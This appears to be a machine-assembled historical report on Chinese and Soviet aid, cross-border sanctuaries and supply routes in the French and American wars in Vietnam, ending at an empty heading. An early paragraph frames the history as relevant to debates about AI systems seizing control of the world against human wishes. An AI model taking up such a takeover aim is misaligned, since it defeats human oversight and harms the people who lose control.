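# Soviet and Chinese aid, cross-border sanctuaries and the Ho Chi Minh Trail in the Vietnam wars

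## The two wars, the countries involved and the terms used

Between 1946 and 1975 Vietnamese communist forces fought two wars, first against France and then against South Vietnam and the United States, and outlasted all three. They relied largely on weapons they could not make. From 1950 China, and later the Soviet Union, sent them rifles, artillery, trucks, missiles and fuel, along with advisers and, in the second war, troops who served in Vietnam. Much of what the forces in the south needed travelled through Laos on the Ho Chi Minh Trail, a network of tracks and roads. Soldiers who used the trail rested and re-equipped in camps across the border in Laos and Cambodia, where for years American ground forces did not follow them.

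The wars also come up in arguments about AI takeover, in which AI systems pursuing their own goals gain control of the world against human wishes. The Libertarian Institute's opinion piece *The Sapper in the Sewer* (2022) cites Vietnam as a reason to hope that humans with inferior technology could resist killing machines and perhaps beat them. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) reviews a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who think humanity would fare like cavalry from 1825 against a modern army. Vietnam's relevance to this dispute depends on how much its communists relied on outside help, so this report covers the history before the comparison.

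### From the French war to the fall of Saigon

Vietnam, Laos and Cambodia made up French Indochina, which Japan occupied during the Second World War. When Japan surrendered in 1945, the communist leader Ho Chi Minh proclaimed an independent Democratic Republic of Vietnam in Hanoi. France returned to reclaim its colony and by December 1946 was at war with Ho's movement, the Viet Minh.

No foreign government recognised Ho's state for three years, until China's new communist government did so in January 1950. That autumn a Viet Minh offensive ended French control of the frontier. This made China what *China and the French Indochina War* (2024) calls the movement's strategic rear. The United States supplied France with money and arms, and gave more of both once the Korean War ended in 1953.

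On 7 May 1954 the Viet Minh's regular army, the People's Army of Vietnam (PAVN), took the French stronghold of Dien Bien Phu. Talks on Indochina opened in Geneva the next day. The accords of 21 July required French forces to move south and Viet Minh forces to move north of a ceasefire line near the 17th parallel, and called for nationwide elections by July 1956. The elections never took place, and the line became the border between North and South Vietnam. North Vietnam's capital was Hanoi, a name historians also use for its leadership. South Vietnam's capital was Saigon, and its main backer was the United States. *The North Vietnamese Homefront* ranks the 17th parallel with the Berlin Wall and Korea's 38th parallel as a symbol of the Cold War.

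Hanoi resumed the armed struggle in the South in 1959. Most of the early fighters were southerners, known as the Viet Cong. Their political organisation was the National Liberation Front, and they took direction from the North. American involvement grew through the early 1960s. In August 1964 an American destroyer skirmished with North Vietnamese torpedo boats in the Gulf of Tonkin. The US Navy reported a second attack two days later, and President Lyndon Johnson ordered the first air strikes on the North. A sustained bombing campaign, Rolling Thunder, began on 2 March 1965. American combat units landed in the South around the same time, and by April 1969 the United States had 543,400 troops in the country.

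The United States reduced its aims as the war went on. Johnson wanted a stable, independent, noncommunist South Vietnam. *The Air Wars in Vietnam* (2024) says his successor, Richard Nixon, would settle for a South that stayed noncommunist for a "decent interval", the return of American prisoners and an exit from the war. American forces left in 1973. In 1975 PAVN tanks broke through the gates of the presidential palace in Saigon.

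| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| December 1946 | War begins between France and the Viet Minh |
| January 1950 | China recognises Ho Chi Minh's government |
| Autumn 1950 | The Viet Minh open the Chinese border |
| 7 May 1954 | Dien Bien Phu falls |
| 21 July 1954 | The Geneva accords divide Vietnam near the 17th parallel |
| 1959 | Hanoi resumes armed struggle in the South and founds Group 559, the PAVN command for the Trail |
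| August 1964 | Gulf of Tonkin incident; first American air strikes on the North |
| March 1965 | Rolling Thunder begins |
| 1968 | Communist forces launch the Tet Offensive across the South; Rolling Thunder ends |
| 1970 | American and South Vietnamese troops enter Cambodia |
| 1972 | Hanoi launches a conventional offensive; the United States resumes heavy bombing and mines the northern ports |
| 1973 | Paris agreement; American forces leave |
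| 30 April 1975 | Saigon falls |

### Borders, ports and the way south

North Vietnam was a little smaller than the US state of Washington. Mountains and forest covered two thirds of it, and about nine tenths of its people lived in the remaining third, the Red River delta and the coastal plains. The US Central Intelligence Agency's *The Economy of North Vietnam* (1973) describes how goods entered and left the country. Two railways and about a dozen roads crossed the northern border into China, the railways at Dong Dang and Lao Cai. Ships carried roughly 90 percent of imports in 1971, and the eastern port of Haiphong handled about 2.1 million of the 2.2 million metric tons that came by sea.

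In 1972 the United States mined North Vietnam's harbours. Imports then moved to the railways and roads from China, with staging bases on the Chinese side of the border. North Vietnam also extended a petroleum pipeline, first built for the forces in Laos, north to the Chinese frontier. The land route was slower to organise, but American forces could not close its Chinese end without attacking China.

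South of the Red River Delta, Vietnam narrows to a strip between the mountains and the sea. The border between the two Vietnams crossed this strip and measured only 76 kilometres from the coast to Laos, so an army moving men and supplies straight down the coast would have met its enemy on a short front. PAVN did build some roads through the demilitarised zone along the border, but the Laotian panhandle to the west offered a larger opportunity. The panhandle is the long southern arm of Laos, which runs beside the narrow part of Vietnam down to Cambodia. Cambodia's border with Vietnam continues from there to the Gulf of Thailand and passes close to Saigon.

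South Vietnam's western land border was more than ten times as long as its northern one, and the countries across it were officially neutral. A column that crossed the mountain passes from North Vietnam into Laos could enter South Vietnam at many points, some of them hundreds of kilometres south of the demilitarised zone. Saigon and its allies could not guard the whole border.

### What each side had

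The other side had no equivalent to American firepower. *The Air Wars in Vietnam* reports that 8 million tons of bombs fell on Southeast Asia between 1964 and 1973. Half fell on South Vietnam, America's ally, roughly 3 million tons on Laos and Cambodia, and the remaining million on North Vietnam. ArcGIS StoryMaps' *Bombing missions of the Vietnam War* gives a slightly lower total of more than 7.5 million tons for 1965 to 1975. That is double the tonnage dropped on Europe and Asia in the Second World War.

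The gap in aircraft was nearly as wide. In the first American raid on the North, in August 1964, fifty-two naval aircraft from two carriers destroyed half of the country's torpedo boats and almost a quarter of its oil. The Soviet Union, which became Hanoi's main source of advanced equipment, delivered 145 aircraft of all types between the start of 1965 and the summer of 1967 (CIA, *The Dependence of North Vietnam on External Sources of Supply*, 1967), no more than American carriers and air bases could launch in a day.

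North Vietnam could not have built replacements itself. It had one steel mill, one cement factory and fewer than ten power stations. The CIA estimated its national product at under $100 a head in 1973, when output was still below its pre-war peak. It also estimated that industry supplied about a fifth of output, half of that from small workshops. The country had no proven oil reserves. It had plenty of coal, but not the kind needed to make steel, and bought most of its coking coal from China. Its farms met 85 to 90 percent of essential food needs, and from 1967 to 1971 it imported at least 400,000 tons of grain a year, nearly all from China and the Soviet Union.

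North Vietnam had a population of about 20 million, and its armed forces took more than a million men from civilian work after 1965. The CIA judged in 1967 that manpower and leadership were about the only direct inputs to the war that North Vietnam provided for itself. Almost all of its military aid came from the Soviet Union and China.

The US Air Force had inherited from the 1930s and the Second World War an "industrial web" theory, which held that bombers could defeat a modern state by destroying the few industries on which all the others depended. The theory was poorly suited to agrarian North Vietnam, where *The Air Wars in Vietnam* describes airmen searching in vain for a component on which the whole country depended. Some of Johnson's advisers hoped that merely threatening the country's few factories would be enough, because they assumed Ho valued them highly. By September 1967 the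 CIA's *Rolling Thunder* (1967) had concluded that the bombing had ended North Vietnam's immediate hopes of economic growth, but that modern industry contributed little to its ability to continue the war. The factories important to its war effort were in the Soviet Union and China, which Johnson did not intend to bomb.

Hanoi needed outside supplies in two very different quantities, the smaller of which sustained the war in the South. In August 1967 the communist forces there numbered about 300,000, of whom 55,000 were North Vietnamese regulars. Their battalions fought on average one day in thirty. The forces used 380 tons of supplies a day, but they got their food from southern rice fields, and only 34 tons, mostly ammunition, had to come from outside South Vietnam. *The Air Wars in Vietnam* estimates that seven 2.5-ton trucks could carry this. At their rated load it would take fourteen,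 which is still a small number.

The other quantity was the flow of goods into North Vietnam that sustained the country during the bombing, including food, fuel, fertiliser, vehicles and anti-aircraft guns. This averaged 5,700 tons a day, while the ports, roads and railways could handle 17,200. In February 1967, analysts at the US Defense Department estimated that unrestrained bombing of these routes and ports, along with mining the harbours, would cut capacity to 7,200 tons a day, still more than the country was using. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed services, had observed in August 1965 that the size of the much smaller flow south was "primarily a function of their own choosing".

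The figure of 34 tons applies to a low-tempo guerrilla war, not to 1972 or 1975, when PAVN attacked with tanks and heavy artillery, which need far more fuel, shells and spare parts. In *The Overall Impact of the US Bombing and Mining Program* (1972), the CIA estimated that Hanoi needed at least 2,700 metric tons of imports a day to meet basic economic needs and sustain periodic heavy fighting in the South. It judged that Hanoi would probably stay above that level even with its ports mined.

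This does not mean that supplies alone won the war. The military analyst Jeffrey Record, quoted in Shao and Zhang's *Reassessment of Beijing's economic and military aid to Hanoi's War, 1964–75*, argues that a weaker side with the better strategy and the stronger will may still need substantial outside help to win. On that view, aid multiplies the strengths a movement already has, so a movement without the will to fight would gain little from it.

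### Interdiction, sanctuary and patron

Interdiction means attacks intended to stop men and supplies before they reach the battlefield. It differs from bombing factories, which aims at production, and from supporting troops already in contact with the enemy. Once it was clear that North Vietnam had little production to destroy, interdiction became a large part of American air operations there and in Laos. Interdiction can be judged using two measures. Input is the tonnage that enters a supply route, and throughput is the tonnage that comes out at the far end. A campaign can destroy many trucks and still fail if the sender can raise input enough to maintain the throughput its army needs.

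A sanctuary is territory where a fighting force can rest, train and store supplies because its enemy cannot or will not attack it there in strength. Sanctuary came in degrees. China was the closest to a complete sanctuary because American policy ruled out attacking it. The United States bombed North Vietnam for years but never invaded it. Camps and depots in Laos and Cambodia came under some of the heaviest bombing of the war, but they remained usable because large enemy ground forces seldom entered and did not stay.

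A patron is an outside power that supplies, trains or protects a fighting side without being a full belligerent itself. The United States was France's patron in the first war and South Vietnam's at the start of the second, until in 1965 it became a belligerent. China sat close to the edge of the definition. It sent hundreds of thousands of air-defence and logistics troops into North Vietnam over the course of the second war, but it never joined the ground fighting in the South. A patron can give four things:

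1. Materiel, meaning weapons and ammunition but also fuel, trucks, food and medicine. The recipient can store it, and so can fight on for a while if the patron loses interest.
2. Expertise: advisers who help to plan campaigns, and instructors who teach people to fly a fighter or operate a radar. Some weapons are useless without it.
3. Manpower, in the form of the patron's own soldiers or labourers. They can help without going near the front, since a foreign crew that repairs a railway frees local men to fight.
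4. A deterrent threat, the prospect that the patron will enter the war if the enemy goes too far. Johnson remembered China's intervention in Korea, and he forbade any military action that Beijing or Moscow might take as a threat to North Vietnam's survival.

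## Chinese advisers, training and supplies against France, 1950–1954

For the first three years of the war, the Viet Minh armed themselves with captured French weapons, others bought from the Chinese Nationalist troops who occupied northern Vietnam in 1945 and 1946, and 30,000 rifles that the Japanese had seized from the French. *The Role of the Sanctuary in Insurgency* (Zasloff, 1967), a study for the RAND Corporation and the US Air Force, found that the Viet Minh operated only at battalion level until Chinese communist troops reached the border in December 1949. By the spring of 1954 they could use more than four divisions and heavy artillery to besiege a French garrison. Chinese help explains part of that change, but historians still disagree about how much.

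### How the aid began

Ho Chi Minh asked the Chinese leader, Mao Zedong, for help by letter in August 1949, and in January 1950 he went to ask in person. He reached Beijing on the 30th and told his hosts that he had walked barefoot for seventeen days to get to China. Mao was in Moscow negotiating with Stalin, so Ho made his case to Liu Shaoqi, the second-ranking Chinese leader, who advised Mao to grant all of Ho's requests. Mao agreed and, at Ho's request, telephoned Stalin, who allowed Ho to make a secret visit.

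In Moscow, Stalin agreed to recognise Ho's government but referred Ho's request for aid to the Chinese. Stalin cared mainly about Europe, and *China and the French Indochina War* describes him as suspicious of Ho's intentions and doubtful of his government's abilities. He and Liu had also agreed the previous summer that China would take the larger part in promoting revolution in East Asia. Mao and his premier, Zhou Enlai, promised Ho all the help they could give.

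China had its own security reasons for helping the Viet Minh. Nationalist units had fled into the borderlands after losing China's civil war, and Mao thought he might soon face a military confrontation with Western powers in Korea, Indochina or the Taiwan Strait. Luo (1992), whom Beijing sent as an envoy to the Viet Minh in January 1950, recalls in his memoir, *A Glorious Model of Proletarian Internationalism*, Mao saying that the help was mutual, because the Vietnamese would remove a threat to China's southern border if they drove out the French.

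In April the Vietnamese party asked for military advisers, and the Chinese leaders decided to form the Chinese Military Advisory Group (CMAG). Its 79 officers, led by Wei Guoqing, an army corps commander, arrived in August. Mao told them to help the Viet Minh build a regular army and to help plan and carry out major operations. Luo headed a separate group that worked on civil problems, mainly food and currency. He stayed eight years, though he had expected to be away for only three months.

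### The border campaign of 1950

Large Chinese shipments could not get through while French forts held the frontier. In February 1950 PAVN tried and failed to open a northwestern route to China's Yunnan province. Both points come from *Cao Bằng, Battle of*, an entry in the dictionary of the war that the historian Christopher Goscha compiled at the Université du Québec à Montréal.

The PAVN prepared for the second attempt partly inside China. Mao let PAVN troops move to the Wenshan district of Yunnan to rest, re-equip and train, and Chinese advisers reorganised them into two large formations. A French intelligence officer later told Zasloff that as many as eighteen battalions crossed the border before the campaign. By Chinese figures, China also delivered more than 14,000 guns, 1,700 machine guns, about 150 artillery pieces and 2,800 tons of grain between April and September, along with ammunition,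 medicine, uniforms and communications equipment.

The Viet Minh's leaders had hoped to attack at two points, Lao Cai in the west and Cao Bang in the east, but they were short of grain and dropped Lao Cai. In mid-July Chen Geng, a Chinese general whom Ho had requested by name, arrived to help plan the attack on Cao Bang. Chen did not want to storm the town. PAVN would proceed in four steps:

1. Destroy some French motor units and a few small posts, which would give the troops experience and confidence.
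2. Surround Cao Bang and take the strongholds around it one at a time.
3. Intercept the reinforcements that the French would send from Lang Son, further down the frontier.
4. Seize the town last.

Beijing approved the plan within four days, and CMAG officers joined PAVN headquarters down to battalion level.

The Viet Minh also had a leaked French report by General Georges Revers, who had inspected Indochina in 1949 and recommended giving up Cao Bang and Lang Son. PAVN's commander, Vo Nguyen Giap, therefore had good reason to expect that the garrisons would eventually leave by road. The campaign began on 16 September with an attack on Dong Khe, a post on the road that linked Cao Bang with the interior. The post fell after 48 hours, according to Nguyen's *Chinese military advisors in Vietnam in the early 1950s*. The French sent five battalions against Thai Nguyen, the Viet Minh's capital, but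 Chen insisted on increasing the pressure at Cao Bang. On 3 October the French began to withdraw along Route Coloniale 4, a narrow road through difficult country. Giap attacked the main column with artillery and two regiments, and French attempts to relieve it failed. By the middle of the month the French had lost or abandoned all their forts near the frontier.

Chinese party statistics give the lowest count of French losses, at seven battalions and nearly 3,000 men, even though they come from the winning side. Zasloff gives 6,000 men and the UQAM entry some 7,000, most of them prisoners. The French also left behind more than 8,000 rifles, 940 machine guns, 125 mortars and 450 trucks. In a few weeks, PAVN captured over half as many rifles and machine guns as China had supplied in six months.

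Cadeau (2022), in *Cao Bang 1950. Premier désastre français en Indochine*, regards the French defeat at Cao Bang as the turning point of the war, four years before Dien Bien Phu. China then extended its railway from Nanning to the frontier near Lang Son, and Vietnamese labourers built roads under Vietnamese and Chinese engineers. The French air force attacked the traffic once it was inside Vietnam, but had too few aircraft to threaten the depots in southern China, even if the French government had been willing to risk the consequences.

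Vietnamese soldiers could also train undisturbed in China, which had schools for officers, engineers and tank crews. About 40,000 had trained there by 1954. The CIA's *Chinese Communist and Soviet Military Aid to the Viet Minh* (1951) describes one class of 1,200 men who finished training at Fangcheng, near the coast, in November 1950. They left as a regiment of three battalions with 700 rifles, 36 machine guns and 15 mortars. The paper lists no artillery for them, but PAVN was acquiring many such units. Between April 1949 and June 1951, its regular battalions increased from 32 to 117, while its part-regular regional battalions fell from 137 to 37, so much of the growth probably came from upgrading men who were already fighting.

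### Defeat in the delta and the turn to the northwest

Giap next attacked the Red River Delta, the French stronghold around Hanoi, with the endorsement of his Chinese advisers and the leaders in Beijing. Between late December 1950 and June 1951 he sent his best units into three offensives, and they suffered heavy casualties from French artillery in all three. The new French commander, General Jean de Lattre de Tassigny, then seized Hoa Binh, a town on the route between the Viet Minh's northern and southern territories. PAVN assaulted the French positions there for three months and again lost heavily before withdrawing. The French soon left too, because they needed the troops to protect the delta from guerrillas whom Giap had sent in on Luo's advice. Goscha notes in *The Battle of Dien Bien Phu* that PAVN kept Hoa Binh province more because of this French decision than because of a victory.

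Early in 1952 Luo and CMAG proposed shifting the fighting to the mountainous northwest, next to Laos, where French garrisons were far from their bases around Hanoi. PAVN would spend the first half of the year on training and small operations, clear the northwest in the second half, and use it in 1953 as a base for entering upper Laos. Both parties' leaders accepted the plan.

The Vietnamese then asked whether China would send "volunteers", the name Beijing used for the army it had sent to Korea. On 22 July 1952 China's Central Military Commission refused outright, citing a long-standing principle that Chinese troops should not operate across this border. It instead advised the Vietnamese to concentrate their forces, take the easiest targets first, and start with the town of Nghia Lo. Eight PAVN regiments attacked there in October and took most of the French posts in the area within ten days.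 By May 1953 the Viet Minh controlled large parts of northwestern Vietnam and upper Laos.

That summer Giap proposed going back to the delta, and on 22 August 1953 the Vietnamese Politburo, the party's ruling committee, agreed. Luo, who was at the meeting, reported the decision to Beijing, which sent urgent telegrams on the 27th and 29th. The Chinese leaders wanted PAVN to clear the Lai Chau area in the far northwest, followed by northern and central Laos, and then extend the war towards southern Laos and Cambodia to put pressure on Saigon. Ho sided with them. After much debate in September the Politburo reversed its decision, and in November PAVN regiments marched on Lai Chau. The French commander, now General Henri Navarre, responded by dropping six parachute battalions into the valley of Dien Bien Phu.

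### What China contributed at Dien Bien Phu

During the siege China sent more than 200 trucks, 10,000 barrels of oil, 100 artillery pieces, 3,000 guns, 60,000 shells, about 2.4 million bullets and 1,700 tons of grain. It also sent back four Vietnamese anti-aircraft battalions that had been training in China. Anti-aircraft fire helped close the airstrip on which the garrison depended. Many of the weapons were Soviet models, including PAVN's 76 anti-aircraft guns of 37 mm calibre and its twelve multiple rocket launchers, but UQAM's *Aid, Soviet* attributes most deliveries of such equipment to Chinese stockpiles.

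PAVN's most destructive weapons were its 105 mm howitzers. The journalist Jules Roy counted 24, while Zasloff's French intelligence source counted twelve, of which China had supplied eight. French gunners had expected little danger from them because artillery normally fires from behind a hill, and the crests around the valley were too high for that. PAVN instead put its guns on the slopes facing the French and fired directly at them, a technique the Chinese had used in Korea.

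When French defences stopped the assault that began on 30 March, Beijing summoned engineers from its army in Korea to advise on trenches and tunnels. On 9 April the Central Military Commission guaranteed enough ammunition to finish the battle. It also suggested tactics through Wei, such as destroying the underground defences one section at a time with concentrated fire and consolidating each captured position at once, however small. Two Chinese-trained Vietnamese battalions with recoilless guns and the rocket launchers arrived just before the final attack in May.

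The Americans were also trying to pass on what they had learned in Korea. *Lost in Translation* (Haun and Jackson, 2025) concludes that China gave its side the more effective combination of advice and assistance, but that local conditions also favoured the Vietnamese. The Viet Minh still had to get supplies to the battlefield, so they mobilised tens of thousands of porters to carry them through the mountains on their backs, on bicycles and with draft animals. Navarre had not thought this possible on such a scale.

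### Chinese and American aid compared

There is no agreed figure for total Chinese aid. Vietnamese sources put it at 21,517 tons from May 1950 to June 1954, according to UQAM's *Aid, Chinese Communist*. Zasloff's estimates come from French army records. Dividing the Vietnamese figures by the number of months in each period makes the two series comparable.

| Period | Vietnamese figures, total tons | Average tons a month | French estimates, tons a month |
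|---|---|---|---|
| May–December 1950 | 3,983 | about 500 | no estimate |
| 1951 | 6,086 | about 510 | 10–20 |
| 1952 | 2,160 | 180 | 250 late in the year |
| 1953 | 4,400 | about 370 | 400–600 |
| January–June 1954 | 4,892 | about 820 | 1,500 in March, 4,000 in June |

The two series disagree most in 1951. If the Vietnamese figures are right, the French missed nearly all of the aid in the year when PAVN was expanding fastest. The French also seem to have overestimated the flow in 1954, since one month at 4,000 tons would leave less than 900 tons for the other five months.

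The dip in 1952 is hard to interpret. The French bombed truck garages and warehouses that year and at one point claimed to have cut the flow from 1,500 tons a month to 250, but their starting figure is three times the Vietnamese average for 1951. The Vietnamese figures do fall by nearly two thirds, but PAVN needed less because it spent half of 1952 retraining and fighting on a small scale.

By any of these counts, American aid to France was far larger. The United States delivered 286,000 tons of material between September 1950 and May 1953, according to UQAM's *Aid, American*. That is thirteen times what the Vietnamese say they received from China in the whole war. The American share of the war's cost rose from about 40 percent in 1952 to almost 80 percent in 1954.

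The French officer responsible for tracking Chinese aid estimated that it made up less than a fifth of the Viet Minh's material. Fuel and ammunition accounted for about three quarters of the shipments. By 1950 the Viet Minh had men, leaders and popular support but lacked trained specialists, heavy weapons and shells, so even a small tonnage of the right goods made a large difference. In early 1954 the French side had about 420,000 troops, against 300,000 to 400,000 for the Viet Minh, but had to hold towns and roads across the country while Giap chose where to attack.

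Chinese help also hurt the Viet Minh by making Washington more willing to pay for a French colonial war. Zasloff doubts that there would have been nearly as much American aid without it. But Mao's victory would probably have brought some American money to Indochina even if he had sent the Viet Minh nothing. France stepped up its appeals for American help in April 1949, when the Chinese communists were winning their civil war, and signed a provisional agreement that December, before Ho had reached Beijing.

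### Who deserves the credit

For decades both communist governments denied any aid. Secrecy let the Viet Minh present the war as a purely Vietnamese struggle and reduced the risk of American intervention. President Eisenhower later wrote that in 1954 there was no incontrovertible evidence of overt Chinese participation. But in April of that year his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, told Congress about a Chinese general at Giap's headquarters, Chinese gun crews, and Chinese drivers for a thousand trucks. French intelligence officers thought this greatly exaggerated. When Roy visited Hanoi in 1963, PAVN officers were indignant at the suggestion that they had taken orders from foreigners, and Giap called it a legend.

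Historians who use Chinese records give a different account. *China and the French Indochina War* reports that Chinese advisers proposed most of the successful campaigns and that Wei was with Giap at Dien Bien Phu as his chief adviser. Dulles was right at least that a Chinese general was there. Some Chinese scholars go further and call the advisers indispensable. The Chinese side also maintains that the advisers corrected Giap's mistakes at Dien Bien Phu. Chen's diary describes Giap as "slippery and not very upright and honest" with his Chinese comrades.

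Giap gave his own version in a memoir of 1,360 pages, about ten of which mention Chinese advisers. He wrote that he lost far too many men when he followed their advice to attack in human waves, and that he then stopped listening to them. He presented the most important decision at Dien Bien Phu, to call off an attack planned for 25 January 1954, as his alone.

Each side's evidence has an obvious weakness. Much of the Chinese case rests on an official history of CMAG published in 1990, eleven years after China and Vietnam fought a war. Luo's memoir, written for a volume in memory of Mao, is also the source for a letter of 14 October 1950 in which Ho called Chinese and Soviet assistance the principal cause of the border victory. Ho had good reason to flatter a patron from whom he wanted more, but the letter does not fit Giap's near silence.

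Accounts also differ on whether Beijing's telegrams were orders or suggestions. Luo recalled that Mao regularly added that his views were for reference only. Mao also warned him not to behave like Li De, a German whom Moscow had sent to advise the Chinese Red Army in the 1930s and whom Mao blamed for terrible losses. The best evidence comes from August 1953, when the Vietnamese Politburo dropped a plan of Giap's within weeks of adopting it because Beijing objected. Beijing thus had more influence than Giap acknowledged in his account. But the Politburo argued at length and Ho's support mattered, so the Vietnamese leaders were still making the decision. Chinese advice was also sometimes bad, as when the advisers backed the disastrous delta offensives of 1951.

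In 1952 the Viet Minh asked for Chinese soldiers, then won the northwest campaign without them. The request contradicts the view of Zasloff, who wrote without access to Chinese records and believed that the Viet Minh wanted supplies and would have accepted large numbers of Chinese soldiers only if the Americans intervened.

Nguyen quotes two historians whose judgements are easier to reconcile than the participants'. Shawn McHale holds that Chinese supplies, training and advice did more to revive the Viet Minh after 1950 than the Vietnamese have admitted. William Duiker thinks it misleading to imply that the Viet Minh could not have won without outside help. Goscha's 2022 book on the war, introduced in New Mandala's *NBSEAS on “The Road to Dien Bien Phu”*, stresses "war communism", the building of a party-run state that could mobilise a whole society for battle. China contributed to this too.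 The Vietnamese borrowed its methods for disciplining the party and army, and Luo's group helped them set up a grain tax and stabilise the currency. Luo claimed that by 1951 the soldiers no longer went hungry.

The evidence fits McHale's view best. Chinese help let PAVN fight large battles years earlier than it otherwise could have. It is hard to see how PAVN could have won at Dien Bien Phu without Chinese shells, though it might still have exhausted France in a longer guerrilla war. Zasloff thought it impossible to judge whether the aid was indispensable, and the Chinese records published since then do not settle the question.

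### The price at Geneva

China asked for no payment, but it expected a say in the peace. Zhou went to the Geneva conference of 1954 hoping to weaken the American embargo on China, win recognition for his country as a great power, and keep American bases out of Indochina. These aims required an agreement. In March, before the talks began, he suggested to Ho and Pham Van Dong, who would lead the Vietnamese delegation, that they might accept a dividing line across Vietnam. The Soviet leaders also wanted a settlement.

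After Dien Bien Phu fell, Dong raised his demands to virtual control of most of Vietnam and recognition for the communist-backed movements in Laos and Cambodia, while denying that Vietnamese troops were in either country. On 15 June Zhou told him that this position would wreck the talks, and proposed withdrawing the troops in the hope that France would concede partition in return. The Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, backed Zhou, and Dong gave way.

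Zhou met Ho and Giap in early July at Liuzhou, in southern China. Giap reported that the enemy still had about 470,000 troops to PAVN's 300,000 and held the big cities. Zhou asked how long it would take to conquer all of Indochina if France sent reinforcements and the United States stayed out. Giap answered two to three years, or more likely three to five. Zhou then argued that asking for too much would bring the Americans in. Ho agreed to seek a line at the 16th parallel and, if necessary, to accept the 17th. Dong had at one point asked for the 13th, some 400 kilometres further south. He had also wanted elections within six months, but the accords allowed two years.

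Members of the Vietnamese delegation complained to the *New York Times* that Zhou and Molotov had forced them to accept too little, and that they would have controlled almost all of Vietnam within a year. Giap's private estimate makes that doubtful. Asselin (2010) challenges the common view that the Vietnamese were passive victims of their allies, and other evidence supports him. Ho and Giap had their own reasons to stop fighting. PAVN had suffered badly at Dien Bien Phu, and the appointment in June of Ngo Dinh Diem, an anticommunist with American connections, as premier in Saigon seemed to make American intervention more likely. Allied pressure on them over Laos and Cambodia, though, is well documented. On 18 July Zhou agreed with the French premier, Pierre Mendès France, to stop supporting a separate communist administration in two Laotian provinces, even though Dong was still demanding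 one. Dong was reportedly furious, and resentment over Geneva later contributed to Hanoi's quarrels with Beijing.

Supplies kept arriving after the ceasefire. Between July and September 1954 the Viet Minh received 11,546 tons of weapons and equipment and 1,116 vehicles that China and the Soviet Union had budgeted for that year but not yet delivered. By the Vietnamese count, this tonnage was more than half of what China had sent during the previous four years of war.

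## Chinese arms and troops in North Vietnam, 1964–1975

China kept arming North Vietnam after the Geneva accords, though at a modest rate. The US Army historian Erik Villard, in a 2022 article for HistoryNet, counts 240,000 infantry weapons and 2,730 artillery pieces sent between 1955 and 1963. In 1965, the first year of sustained American bombing, China sent almost as many firearms as it had in those nine years, and it also began to send soldiers.

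### Rifles first, then tanks and trucks

The fullest yearly figures come from a history of the Chinese army that two Chinese writers published in 1989. The authorities soon withdrew it, reportedly because it contained confidential information, which is some reason to trust it. Shao and Zhang reproduce many of its numbers, and the figures below for 1966 and 1967 are calculated from the percentages and two-year totals they give.

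| Year | Firearms | Artillery pieces | Shells |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1964 | 80,500 | 1,205 | 335,000 |
| 1965 | 220,767 | 4,439 | 1.8 million |
| 1966 | about 141,000 | about 3,360 | about 1.06 million |
| 1967 | about 146,600 | 3,984 | about 1.36 million |
| 1968 | 219,899 | 7,087 | 2.08 million |
| 1969 | 139,900 | 3,906 | 1.35 million |
| 1970 | 101,800 | 2,212 | 397,000 |
| 1971–73, total | no figure | 27,048 | 6.32 million |

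Small-arms ammunition followed the same pattern, rising from 25 million rounds in 1964 to 248 million in 1968, then falling to 29 million in 1970. Beijing's quarrels with Hanoi and Moscow contributed a good deal to these swings.

China sent about 1.05 million firearms from 1964 to 1970. In late 1967 the North Vietnamese regular army and the communist forces in the South together had roughly 700,000 men, so the shipments were enough to arm all of them, replace heavy losses and leave some for the militia.

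The mix of Chinese arms changed after 1970. China delivered more artillery pieces in 1971–73 than in the previous seven years combined, along with 420 tanks, 13,979 trucks and 100 naval vessels. Chinese factories could not keep up with Hanoi's requests, so Beijing took equipment from its own army. Deliveries then fell, and in 1975 China sent about half as many artillery pieces and less than half as many shells as in 1973. The Chinese equipment PAVN used in its final offensive had therefore mostly arrived by the end of 1973.

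The CIA's *Review of the Situation in Vietnam* (1967) lists 320 Chinese artillery pieces for 1965, far fewer than the 4,439 in the Chinese records. The Chinese total probably includes mortars and recoilless guns, which are small and easy to miss, while the CIA counted only field and anti-aircraft artillery. But the gap is so wide that the CIA may also have missed many guns.

China's military aid was worth less than the Soviet Union's. The CIA valued Chinese military aid from 1965 to mid-1967 at $225 million, about a fifth of the total, and Soviet military aid at $830 million. Soviet aid went mainly into missiles, radar and aircraft to defend the North, while China concentrated on the ground forces and the war in the South. Time's *Peking vs. Hanoi (Contd.)*, from 1978, credits China with 80 percent of the Viet Cong's weapons. The article gives no source, but the figure is compatible with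 China's smaller share of aid by value, because rifles cost far less than missile batteries.

### Twenty billion yuan or twenty billion dollars

According to official Chinese history, all aid to Vietnam from the 1950s to 1975 was worth more than 20.36 billion yuan, of which 1.4 billion was interest-free loans. The figure that circulates in English is $20 billion, but sources differ on which years it covers. HISTORY.com's *China recognizes Democratic Republic of Vietnam* (2009) applies it to 1950–1970, and a book description on Hoopla, a digital library service, to the years after 1964. Shao and Zhang write that aid up to 1975, plus the cost of deploying Chinese troops, exceeded $20 billion at the exchange rates of the time.

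Hoopla puts Chinese military aid for 1955–63 at $106 million, and Shao and Zhang put it at 320 million yuan for 1956–63, which gives a rough exchange rate of three yuan to the dollar. At that rate, 20.36 billion yuan would be about $6.7 billion. Time reported that Deng Xiaoping, then China's vice premier, told Thai journalists in 1978 that China had given Vietnam $10 billion. For that to equal 20.36 billion yuan, the rate would have to be about two yuan to the dollar.

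If the aid was worth $7–10 billion, the troops must have cost at least another $10 billion for the larger total to be right. China never had more than 170,000 soldiers in North Vietnam at once. Even if that many had stayed for five full years, $10 billion would come to nearly $12,000 per soldier per year, which is implausible for a country as poor as China.

The $20 billion figure most likely arose because someone read yuan as dollars and others copied the mistake. Valuing the weapons at world-market prices might also produce a higher total, but Shao and Zhang describe a different calculation. The CIA valued all Chinese military and economic aid from 1965 to mid-1967 at $390 million. Chinese aid grew a great deal after that, but hardly enough to reach $20 billion.

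Agreements between the two governments also do not reliably show how much aid arrived. In 1966 China promised 600 million yuan in economic and technical aid but delivered 100 million, while the Cultural Revolution was disrupting its economy. It carried the rest over to the following year.

### The railway troops and engineers

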